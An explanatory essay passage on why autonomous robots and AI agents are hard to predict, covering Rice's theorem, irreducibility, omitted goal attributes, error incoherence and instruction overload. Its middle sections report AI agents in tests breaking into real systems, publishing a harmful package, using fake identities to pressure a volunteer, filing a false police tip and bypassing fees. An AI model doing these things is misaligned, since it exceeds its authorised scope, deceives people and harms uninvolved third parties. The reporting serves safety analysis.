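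In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some expert commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo had calculated that a human would play that move about one time in 10,000. The program won that game and the match, 4–1.

Vinge and Yudkowsky's point applies only when an observer has good evidence that one player is stronger. Before the match, many experts expected Lee to win because they did not know how strong AlphaGo had become. Even with good evidence, the stronger player can lose, as AlphaGo did in the fourth game after Lee played a surprising move of his own.

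An observer also has to know what the player is trying to achieve. In Go, the aim is to win, and where the stones end up doesn't otherwise matter. But a city robot might deliver every parcel on time by driving through flower beds. If the robot's instructions leave out something its owner cares about, she may correctly predict that it will achieve its stated goal and still have little idea whether she will be pleased with the result.

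A weaker player can predict some of a stronger player's moves, such as an obvious recapture in chess. Even engineers who play poorly can get a program's next move by running a copy of it from the same position, provided they reproduce any random choices.

### Rice's theorem

No checking program can correctly determine, for every robot, whether the robot's code could ever make it do something dangerous. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

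The proof for one property, whether a robot will ever unlock its hatch, runs as follows:

- Suppose a checker could always tell whether a robot's program will ever unlock the hatch.
- Take any other program, P. Write a robot program that first runs P, with the hatch disconnected, and unlocks the hatch only if P finishes.
- The robot unlocks its hatch exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program will finish.
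- Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the hatch checker cannot exist.

Turing's own proof uses a program that applies the supposed procedure for predicting whether programs finish to itself, and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program runs for ever if the prediction is that it will finish, and finishes otherwise, so the prediction is always wrong for this program.

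Some programs can still be checked despite Rice's theorem. A programmer can read the 32 entries in the corridor robot's table and prove that the robot never drives forward when something is ahead. A checker can also be useful even if it sometimes returns "don't know" or rejects some safe programs to avoid accepting any dangerous ones. Engineers can then rewrite a program until the checker accepts it.

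Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program with finite memory has finitely many possible states, so in principle a checker could examine all of them. In practice there are often too many to check, since one kilobyte of memory can be in 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. This is the state-space explosion that Sparrow and colleagues described, and it does not depend on Rice's theorem.

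The theorem rules out a single automatic test that would settle such questions for every machine. It does not prove that advanced machines must be unpredictable, because it applies equally to a general checker for simple robots programmed in an ordinary language, and it has no bearing on how often a particular robot will fail. As decisions become more complex, engineers have to keep the software in a form they can check.

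### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes are easy to predict far ahead. If the corridor robot repeats the same 20-step round trip without interruption, a dispatcher can find where it will be after 1,000,007 steps by dividing by 20. The remainder is 7, so the robot will be where it was after step 7.

Stephen Wolfram argued in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that many processes allow no such shortcut. The only way to learn the result is to carry out about as much computation as the process itself performs. He calls this computational irreducibility, and his examples include very simple programs. One of them, Rule 30, works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell becomes black if exactly one of two statements is true:

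- The neighbour to its left is black.
- The cell itself or the neighbour to its right is black.

Starting from a single black cell, this rule produces a pattern whose middle column looks random. Nobody has found a quick way to calculate the millionth cell in that column, or proved that none exists. This is a common difficulty with the idea, since a failure to find a shortcut may only mean that people haven't looked hard enough.

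To know exactly which way a robot will turn after its next 10,000 decisions, a dispatcher might have to simulate its planning software through all 10,000. A fast computer could do this in less time than the robot takes to drive. The greater problem in a city is that the simulation also requires predictions of what every pedestrian and driver will do.

Irreducibility concerns exact results, and people often need only rough ones. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible programs become predictable when an observer groups their cells into blocks and ignores the fine detail. This worked even for one program that can in principle carry out any computation. But a given machine may have no such simplification, or the simplification may leave out details that matter. For example, a dispatcher may know from her records that 95% of trips take under 40 minutes,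 even if she can't predict a single turn, but she can't learn from them which trip will block an ambulance.

### The price of simplicity

Limiting a robot to a few simple rules can make it easier to predict, but may leave it with too few responses for the situations it meets. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this problem in 1956 with his law of requisite variety. According to the law, a regulator, meaning anything meant to keep a result steady, needs enough different responses for the disturbances it faces.

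Suppose the robot may meet 12 kinds of obstruction and has three possible responses. It must use at least one of those responses for four or more kinds. If the same response to different obstructions always leads to different results, there will be at least four results. In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses then produce at least *D*/*R* results. To guarantee a single result, such as a parcel delivered on time, the robot would need 12 responses.

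The robot needs a larger set of responses under these conditions, but it also has to recognise each obstruction and choose the right response, and having more responses gives it more ways to choose badly. Scharre calls the complexity of more capable systems "a double-edged sword" for a similar reason. A more sophisticated machine can cope with more situations but is harder for its operator to predict.

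The law is less demanding than it may first appear because its condition about different results often isn't met. Open windows, sunshine and a roomful of guests all disturb a room's temperature, but a thermostat needs only "on" and "off" because each disturbance makes the room either too warm or too cold. Similarly, a robot whose only job is to avoid collisions can respond well to nearly every obstruction by stopping. A robot that can only stop will hit very little, but it will stay behind a parked van until someone moves the van, so it needs a greater variety of responses to be useful.

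Extra actions can also make a machine safer. A robot that can only drive forward and stop may have no good option if a lorry blocks the far side of a road it has started to cross. One that can also reverse can back out of the traffic.

### How actions combine

Designers often approve actions one at a time, but a machine combines them into plans. Suppose the city robot is allowed to drive through open gates and to tell customers that their parcels have arrived. It reaches a locked courtyard with a parcel for somebody who is out. It could send an arrival message to another customer inside, wait for her to open the gate, and drive in. The robot's owner had approved both actions but had not considered that it might use a false message to get a gate opened.

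A program that searches for ways to reach a goal can find such a plan even if nobody has written it down. As in the corridor robot example, the number of possible sequences grows much faster than the number of actions, so designers can consider only a small share of the sequences.

The delivery robot's physical design at least limits what it can do. Software agents, which can browse the web, run programs and send messages, have no comparable limit. Each website offers new actions, and some actions make others possible. For example, opening an account may allow an agent to publish something or buy a service.

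Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a real public registry during a test that was supposed to take place entirely inside a simulation. The model found that publishing the package would let it advance, but it first needed an account, which required an email address. It tried several ways to get one, backing out of those that failed, before eventually publishing the package. Nobody had given the model a plan containing these steps, and Anthropic says the lengths it went to fell short of ideal behaviour.

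Listing forbidden actions has the same weakness as listing approved ones. In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. The model used a form on that page to send the Philadelphia police a false tip. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, its instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The tip would still have looked like a witness statement to the police.

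An unreleased model made a different mistake. It was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but several times, when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, it went to the real website and submitted the real form. This took almost the same actions as filling in the practice copy, but it had consequences outside the test.

### Reach and damage potential

A robot confined to a corridor can inconvenience only the people there. If it can call lifts, people on other floors may have to wait, and if it can update a shared map, it may misdirect vehicles across the city. Its designers then have to consider people who never come near it. During a test of the AI model Mythos 5, the model's software package was public for only about an hour but ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that was not part of the test or its scenario. The model used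 login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

Scharre's concept of damage potential, the harm a system could do before somebody corrects it, helps compare machines whose exact failures are hard to foresee. It depends partly on the inherent hazard of the task and its surroundings. A car is less hazardous on a closed track than in a crowded street. For weapons, Scharre also considers the speed of attacks, the amount of ammunition, the geographic reach and the time between the failure and its correction. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of munitions has far more damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

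Suppose a fault makes a delivery robot leave a parcel at the wrong address every five minutes. A supervisor who walks beside it can stop it after the first. A dispatcher who checks every hour may find 12 misdelivered parcels. If nobody checks for eight hours, the fault could affect 96, but a robot that carries only 20 will run out first. A program that sends ten false delivery notices a second isn't limited by what it can carry, and could send 36,000 in an hour.

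The type of human control affects how soon a correction can come. Scharre distinguishes three types:

- A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for a person's approval.
- A supervised system carries on unless a person intervenes.
- A fully autonomous system gives nobody the chance to intervene in time, like a thermostat that goes wrong while its owner is away from home.

A person who supervises a system only nominally may not help much. In the three seconds that an inattentive driver might need to react, a car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 92 metres, while a delivery robot at walking pace travels about four. Scharre says a steering wheel may be a useful safeguard for an attentive person in a slow car, but gives an inattentive driver in fast, dense traffic only an illusion of control.

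Greater autonomy can lengthen the delay. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) cites aerospace research in which more autonomous machines sometimes gave operators more to think about and left them less aware of what the system was doing. It also warns that events in tightly coupled systems, where one part's behaviour immediately affects the next, may happen too quickly for people to respond.

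Damage potential is only one part of risk, because it does not include how likely the failure is. A fast car that almost never fails may be safer overall than a slow one that often does. Damage potential also differs from the harm that actually follows. A plausible tip could have diverted a murder investigation for weeks. The false homicide tip arrived on 18 July 2026, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September. By then, the police website's spam filter, which Anthropic didn't control, had stopped it from reaching the department's crime centre.

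### Unsanctioned actions in the AISI tests

Some of the best-documented evidence about systems with a wide range of actions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of the runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

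| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases agents nearly succeeded and human vigilance stopped them.

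The conditions were unusual:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and AISI could measure their full abilities.
- It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse.
- In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope.
- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people.

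The faulty instructions do not fully explain what happened, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The internet access explains more. AISI granted it for downloads and did not anticipate that agents would use it to target people. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

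About 8% of the runs contained an unsanctioned action, but this isn't a reliable failure rate even for the same exercise. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. One agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

Follow-up work suggests that the behaviour was easier to predict once people knew about it. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the exercise from a point partway through the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. AISI found that Mythos 5 often continued even when told that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. Because the original run had already gone wrong by the point where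 the replays began, the 83% does not estimate the chance that a fresh run would go the same way.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic's incidents had a different cause. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. In six, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Their task was to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information, and they ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public products. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected.

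Three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the targets were real, but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic found the newer model's decision to stop encouraging, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

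Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 for AISI. These rates are not comparable because Anthropic counted successful break-ins across many tests, while AISI also counted failed attempts in a single exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search missed and which came to light only in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

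Anthropic at first regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' aims, but later changed its assessment. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as also blaming "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions. The revised view fits the evidence better, because the false statement about internet access explains why the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying its target as real.

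Both sets of cases show that capable agents can combine ordinary actions into harmful plans while pursuing an assigned task, and that experienced testers may not foresee this. They do not show how often it happens in ordinary use, where filters are normally on and few people ask a model to carry out a break-in. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did, though this is the company's own judgement.

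The lack of reports from ordinary use is only modestly reassuring, because such actions can go unnoticed. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure, the two it had reached had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also covers behaviour outside formal tests. According to Search Engine Journal, while an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5, the model found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the usual fee. Anthropic considers the cases in its report much less severe than the break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

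## When one system works against its operator's purpose

The robot that delivers on time by driving through flower beds works against its owner's purpose because its goal left something out, and it will probably do the same tomorrow. Another robot might work against her purpose inconsistently, delivering a parcel one day and abandoning a similar one in the same street the next. Trying again may correct an inconsistent failure but usually repeats one that comes from the goal.

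### What a stated goal leaves out

Suppose the owner rewards the city robot only for speed, though she also cares about pedestrians' comfort, the parcels' condition and a quiet street. Speed was nearly enough as a goal in the corridor because the robot could do little harm to the other three there, but in the city the robot can harm all of them.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the goals given to AI systems with contracts, which routinely leave cases uncovered because a complete contract would be impossible or too costly to write. It argues that stating an AI system's goal perfectly is routinely impossible too, so designers should plan for the stated goal to be incomplete.

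*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this gap mathematically. A person values *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources prevent them all from increasing at once. She gives a robot a goal that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The robot then keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal as far as it can.

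If the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is short:

- Suppose an omitted attribute, such as quiet, is still above its minimum.
- The robot could give up a little quiet and use the freed resources to go a little faster.
- Its score would rise, so it has not yet reached its final state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. The example has four attributes. Their sum is the value to the designer, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The same arithmetic works for the robot's speed, the pedestrians' comfort, quiet and the condition of the parcels. Suppose speed starts at 2 and the other three start at 5.

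| Speed | Each of the other three | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 18.4 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

The owner gains at first because the robot has resources to spare. The total is highest at a speed of 5, but nothing makes the robot stop there. A short trial could therefore go well and encourage her to leave the robot running. In the recommendation example, the total also rose, levelled off and then fell, eventually dropping below its starting point whichever two attributes the goal included.

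Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person can end up worse off than any level she cares to name, whatever method the robot uses to raise its score. This requires two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to happen when each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or costs more, than the one before.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

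The table doesn't meet the second condition, because no attribute can fall below zero and the total never drops below 10. A real robot could injure somebody, which the owner would consider far worse than zero comfort. The model also assumes that attributes compete for resources. If a faster route is also quieter, a robot rewarded for speed will get both faster and quieter, at least for a while.

The theorem applies whether a goal omits one attribute out of five or fifty out of a hundred, so it doesn't establish how fast the harm grows as a robot's operation widens. Counting the omitted attributes gives one simple estimate, in which growth is linear rather than exponential. If the owner can specify only three attributes, and the number she cares about within the robot's reach rises from 4 to 40, the number she omits rises from 1 to 37.

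If we extend the table to *L* attributes with the same limit of 100, the best possible total is 10√*L*, but a robot whose goal mentions only *J* of them ends with 10√*J*. A robot rewarded only for speed therefore ends with half the best total when there are four attributes, a quarter when there are 16, and a tenth when there are 100. A different limit on resources would give different figures.

### When an omission does little harm

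Leaving something out of a robot's goal does no harm if the robot cannot affect it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay at their starting values, and the goal values the others as the person does, every gain in the robot's score is a real gain for her. The corridor robot meets this condition largely because the walls limit what it can reach. Meeting it through software is much harder, because the software would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed.

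The owner can also change the goal while the robot is working. In the table, she would stop rewarding speed at 5 and start rewarding whatever mattered most at that point. In the model, this reliably helps if the robot sacrifices attributes left out of its goal only when doing so serves that goal, changes the world slowly enough for her to react, and does not stop her from changing the goal. If the robot might waste resources without limit, her only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

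A system with a flawed goal does less harm when it is less capable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that most known cases of "reward hacking", where a system exploits a loophole in its stated goal, have been benign, and that designers could usually fix the goal. It argues that this would change with extremely capable systems. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over whatever its goal is, while a superintelligent robot given an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it.

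Marklund and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal, judged only by outcomes, will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. The proof applies to an idealised system that knows how its environment works and finds the best possible plan, and it does not show how close any existing system is to that level of capability.

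Once somebody notices what a goal leaves out, the resulting harm can be fairly easy to foresee. An owner who realises that the goal ignores noise can expect the robot to be noisy, even if she can't predict which streets it will disturb.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. The work came out of a research fellowship run by Anthropic. Its authors ran each model many times on the same task and divided its error into two parts:

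Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the intended one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. Incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors average to zero.

Suppose the robot should leave a parcel 10 metres along a street.

- It always leaves the parcel at 14 metres. The squared bias is 4², or 16, the variance is 0, and the incoherence is 0.
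- It leaves half the parcels at 12 metres and half at 16. The average is still 14, so the squared bias is 16. The variance is 4, the error is 20, and the incoherence is 0.2.
- It leaves half at 8 metres and half at 12. The average is correct, so all the error is variance and the incoherence is 1.

The same formula works for a pass-or-fail test of a coding agent, if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose the agent passes in 2 of 10 runs. Its average result is 0.2, so the squared bias is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The error is their sum, 0.8, and the incoherence is 0.16/0.8, or 0.2.

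The incoherence equals the pass rate. For a pass rate *p*, the error is 1 − *p* and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing the variance by the error always leaves *p*.

| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Incoherence here is the chance that a failed test will pass on another attempt. An agent that passes nine times out of ten therefore scores 0.9 for incoherence, though most people would call it fairly consistent.

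Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their coding experiment by using many tests. They divide the total variance across all the tests by the total error. Suppose one agent passes the same half of the tests in every run, and another passes each test in half of its runs. Both have a pass rate of 50%, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second 0.5. The measure does distinguish the two agents, but it can never exceed the average pass rate, so it still depends partly on how successful the agent is.

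*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes a measure without this drawback. The measure compares an agent's variance with the largest variance possible at the same accuracy. By this measure, the agent that always passes the same half has none of the possible variance, and the other agent has all of it.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly asked the leading models for the probability that each answer was correct instead of a single choice, so a model could express doubt rather than be simply right or wrong. They then replaced squared distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If a model only names its choice, however, its incoherence still depends on its success rate. On a question with two options, any model that is right more than half the time has an incoherence close to 1 by this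 measure, and one that is right 20% of the time has an incoherence of about 0.25.

For pass/fail tests, the highest possible incoherence falls as tasks get harder and pass rates drop. The incoherence measured in the paper rose instead, so this dependence on success doesn't explain the paper's main result.

### What the experiments found about length

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and openly available Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These models were current in summer 2025, but developers have since released much stronger ones.

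| Test | What the model does | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU | Answers multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge | At least 30 answers per question |
| SWE-bench Verified | Attempts 500 repairs to real software, which automatic tests then check | 30 attempts per repair |
| Model-Written Evals | Answers questions about matters such as its own survival | 30 answers per question |

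They sorted questions by how much reasoning a model wrote before answering, and coding tasks by how many actions it took. Incoherence rose with length in every comparison, though at different rates. In coding, o3-mini started with the lowest incoherence but rose most steeply, while o4-mini started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same incoherence for a given length of reasoning, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly.

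Runs on harder questions usually involve more reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. They divided each question's runs into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The runs with more reasoning were considerably more incoherent but about as accurate. The same was true of coding runs with more actions.

When the researchers deliberately allowed the models more reasoning, however, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This result suggests that longer reasoning does not by itself make errors less consistent. More likely, a model both reasons for longer and varies its answers when it is unsure. The researchers suggest that larger allowances help because they give a model more chances to go back and correct its mistakes.

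Averaging several answers also reduced incoherence. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and combined them in groups of up to 32. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. For a system with a squared bias of 0.64 and a variance of 0.16, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.04 and the incoherence from 0.2 to about 0.06. But the error would fall only from 0.8 to 0.68, because most of it came from bias. The method is also hard to apply to physical actions such as delivering a parcel, which a robot cannot repeat and average.

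### What the experiments found about size

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar tendency on the hardest questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

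Incoherence can rise even while bias and variance both fall. Suppose a larger model reduces the squared bias from 0.40 to 0.05 and the variance from 0.10 to 0.05. Its total error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. An operator would almost certainly prefer the larger model, even though its individual failures are harder to predict.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the best available result. This optimiser took small steps down the steepest slope of a four-dimensional mathematical "bowl". The researchers recorded 20,000 of its paths and trained models with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step, digit by digit. They then ran each model on its own predictions for 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points.

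Larger models ended nearer the bottom of the bowl, and bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues take this to suggest that models learn the right aim sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. However, these models always output the most likely digit, so repeated runs from the same starting point followed the same path. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points. The smaller models' bias also came from a lack of skill, so it resembles the bias of a poor archer more than that of one aiming at the wrong target.

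### Whether steady progress needs exponentially many constraints

In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues argue that it is very hard to make a general system act as a consistent optimiser. They say that the number of constraints needed for steady progress towards a goal often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the state space. They give no proof in the post.

The claim is reasonable as a count of requirements. If the system has to move closer to its goal from every cell of a grid like the one for sensor readings, it has to meet 10,000 requirements in four dimensions and 10²⁰ in twenty.

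But one rule can meet all of these requirements. In the bowl, a system that always takes a small enough step down the steepest slope makes progress from every point except the bottom. Specifying the bowl also specifies the rule, and it takes 14 numbers in four dimensions and only 230 in twenty. Similarly, a table with 32 entries set out what the corridor robot would do in 10¹⁵ histories. The number of requirements would determine the difficulty only if a system had to learn each one separately. Trained models fall in between, because they learn from a limited number of examples and generalise imperfectly to the rest.

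The paper argues instead that systems which optimise a fixed goal have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, so someone picking a system at random would have no chance of finding one. The same is true of nearly every useful property, including the ability to write grammatical English, which language models have acquired. Developers train systems rather than pick them at random, and they have strong commercial reasons to train them to pursue long tasks consistently. The argument still supports the weaker claim that consistency takes deliberate work.

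### The survey and the word "incoherence"

The idea that more intelligent systems are less coherent comes from a 2023 blog post by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who later co-wrote the paper with Hägele and colleagues. He ran a small survey, which the paper also describes. Four people listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

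The survey measured the impressions of eleven people, and several things could have produced the pattern. A single goal seems to explain a simple organism's behaviour because the organism does few things in few places, while a person or a company does many things in many settings and may look muddled because its goals are more complicated. That would support the idea that a wide range of activity makes a system harder to understand, but not that it makes the system undermine itself. The survey also included famous people, and if becoming famous takes either great intelligence or great single-mindedness, the two qualities may appear opposed among them even if they are unrelated in everyone else.

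The participants rated coherence by how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour, and by how far it avoided undermining itself. The later experiments measured how much of a model's error varied between runs. Critics of the paper objected that this is not what people normally mean by incoherence, and the measure can indeed give strange results:

- A broken program that always returns the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0.
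- A model with a squared bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an incoherence of 99.9%, although it hardly makes any errors.
- A good player of rock-paper-scissors varies her choices on purpose, so variation isn't necessarily a sign of confusion.

The researchers accepted that the word "incoherence", which appears in the conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI*, had caused confusion. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead, and the revised blog post makes clear that the researchers meant only the composition of the errors. They still regard the link with length as their most robust finding, and describe the link with intelligence as inconsistent.

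Critics have also objected that comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question may not fully separate length from difficulty. A question might have one answer that is easy to justify in a few lines and three others that take a page of plausible argument. Long runs would then reach more varied answers because of the question, whatever the model. The experiments show that length and incoherence are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

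More important for an operator, the experiments gave the models clear and suitable goals, such as giving the correct answer or passing every test. Hägele and colleagues say they do not believe these goals contained any significant mistake, so their results do not cover the owner who rewards only speed. They divide bias into how far the model departs from its training goal and how far that goal departs from what people intended. They worry that if a goal is badly chosen, the second part will come to dominate as more capable models eliminate the other errors.

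This is close to what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies, and it limits the paper's prediction that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. A system that behaved well in tests in order to misbehave later would show no bias in those tests either.

Harmful behaviour was fairly consistent in at least one serious case. Mythos 5 began the same attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays of the AISI exercise. Counting a replay without the attack as a pass gives an incoherence of only 0.17, but every replay started from the same point in one faulty run.

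### More instructions at once

An owner might respond to omissions by adding instructions, such as telling the robot to be quick, keep to the left, avoid flower beds and slow down near schools. A longer list leaves out less, but the robot may not follow every instruction on it.

Small failure rates compound over a list of instructions, as they do over the steps of a long run. If a system follows each instruction 94% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow all the instructions in a list of ten about 54% of the time, and all those in a list of 80 less than 1% of the time.

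*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested whether five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, could write a piece that followed 10 to 160 rules at once, such as which words to include or how many paragraphs to write. A program checked each rule. Once the list reached 80 rules, no model produced a response that followed them all, regardless of the list's format or position in the prompt. The study has not undergone peer review, and each combination of settings had only 20 trials.

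A system that still followed 94% of its rules would produce much the same outcome, so the result is less drastic than it sounds. Measuring the share of individual instructions that a model follows would show whether each one becomes harder to follow as the list grows. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a 2025 study that measured this share. In that study, Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 particular words. Even the best model included only 68% of the words when there were 500.

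The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed instructions almost perfectly up to a certain number, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined steeply from early on. With 150 to 200 instructions, models were noticeably more likely to miss the later ones. With the longest lists, their failures were mostly omissions, spread evenly through the list. So even if the owner states everything she wants, the system may not do all of it.

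The longest lists still led to more successes in total, since 68% of 500 words is 340. An owner who wants as many wishes as possible met may therefore do well to write a long list, but a long list is a worse choice if one rule is essential, such as "never enter the road on a red light".

In most of these tests, a longer list also makes the writing task harder. Kutomanov avoided this by using meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another without affecting the other rules. In 642,430 trials, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only about half as many. This is good evidence that the number of rules matters by itself, though it comes from one small and fairly old model.

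Some kinds of instruction are also harder to follow than others. Harada and colleagues report in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) that GPT-4o always included a title when that was the only instruction, but met a specific character count only 62% of the time. Kutomanov adds that their statistical model could predict the share of fully correct answers to within about 10% from the number of instructions alone, even for new combinations. The failure rate therefore rose predictably. The owner could estimate how often her robot would break a rule, but not which rule it would break on a given trip.

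Real agents have longer and more varied instructions. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested models on instructions from actual agent applications and found that performance generally fell as the instructions got longer or included more constraints. According to Kutomanov, even the best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. *AGENTIF* recommends dividing a task into smaller ones with shorter instructions.

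### Running the same task again

A single run can show whether an agent was right, but not whether it is consistent, as *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out about medical agents. Researchers have begun to repeat whole tasks under identical conditions to check for consistency.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks such as scheduling and looking up data, an average of ten runs per model on each task. The agents usually chose the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency score of 0.87 out of 1. The details they gave those tools, such as the wording of a search, were less consistent, with an average score of 0.69.

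When a model chose its tools consistently, its answers were correct about 90% of the time, compared with 61% when it did not. Variation in the details had no clear effect on success. An operator may therefore learn something about an agent's reliability by watching whether its plan changes from run to run, before she knows whether its answers are correct. But the link may exist simply because agents both repeat themselves and succeed on easy tasks.

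Agents can also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analysed simulated financial data to decide whether it contained a pattern that could predict returns. Each agent analysed each data set three times.

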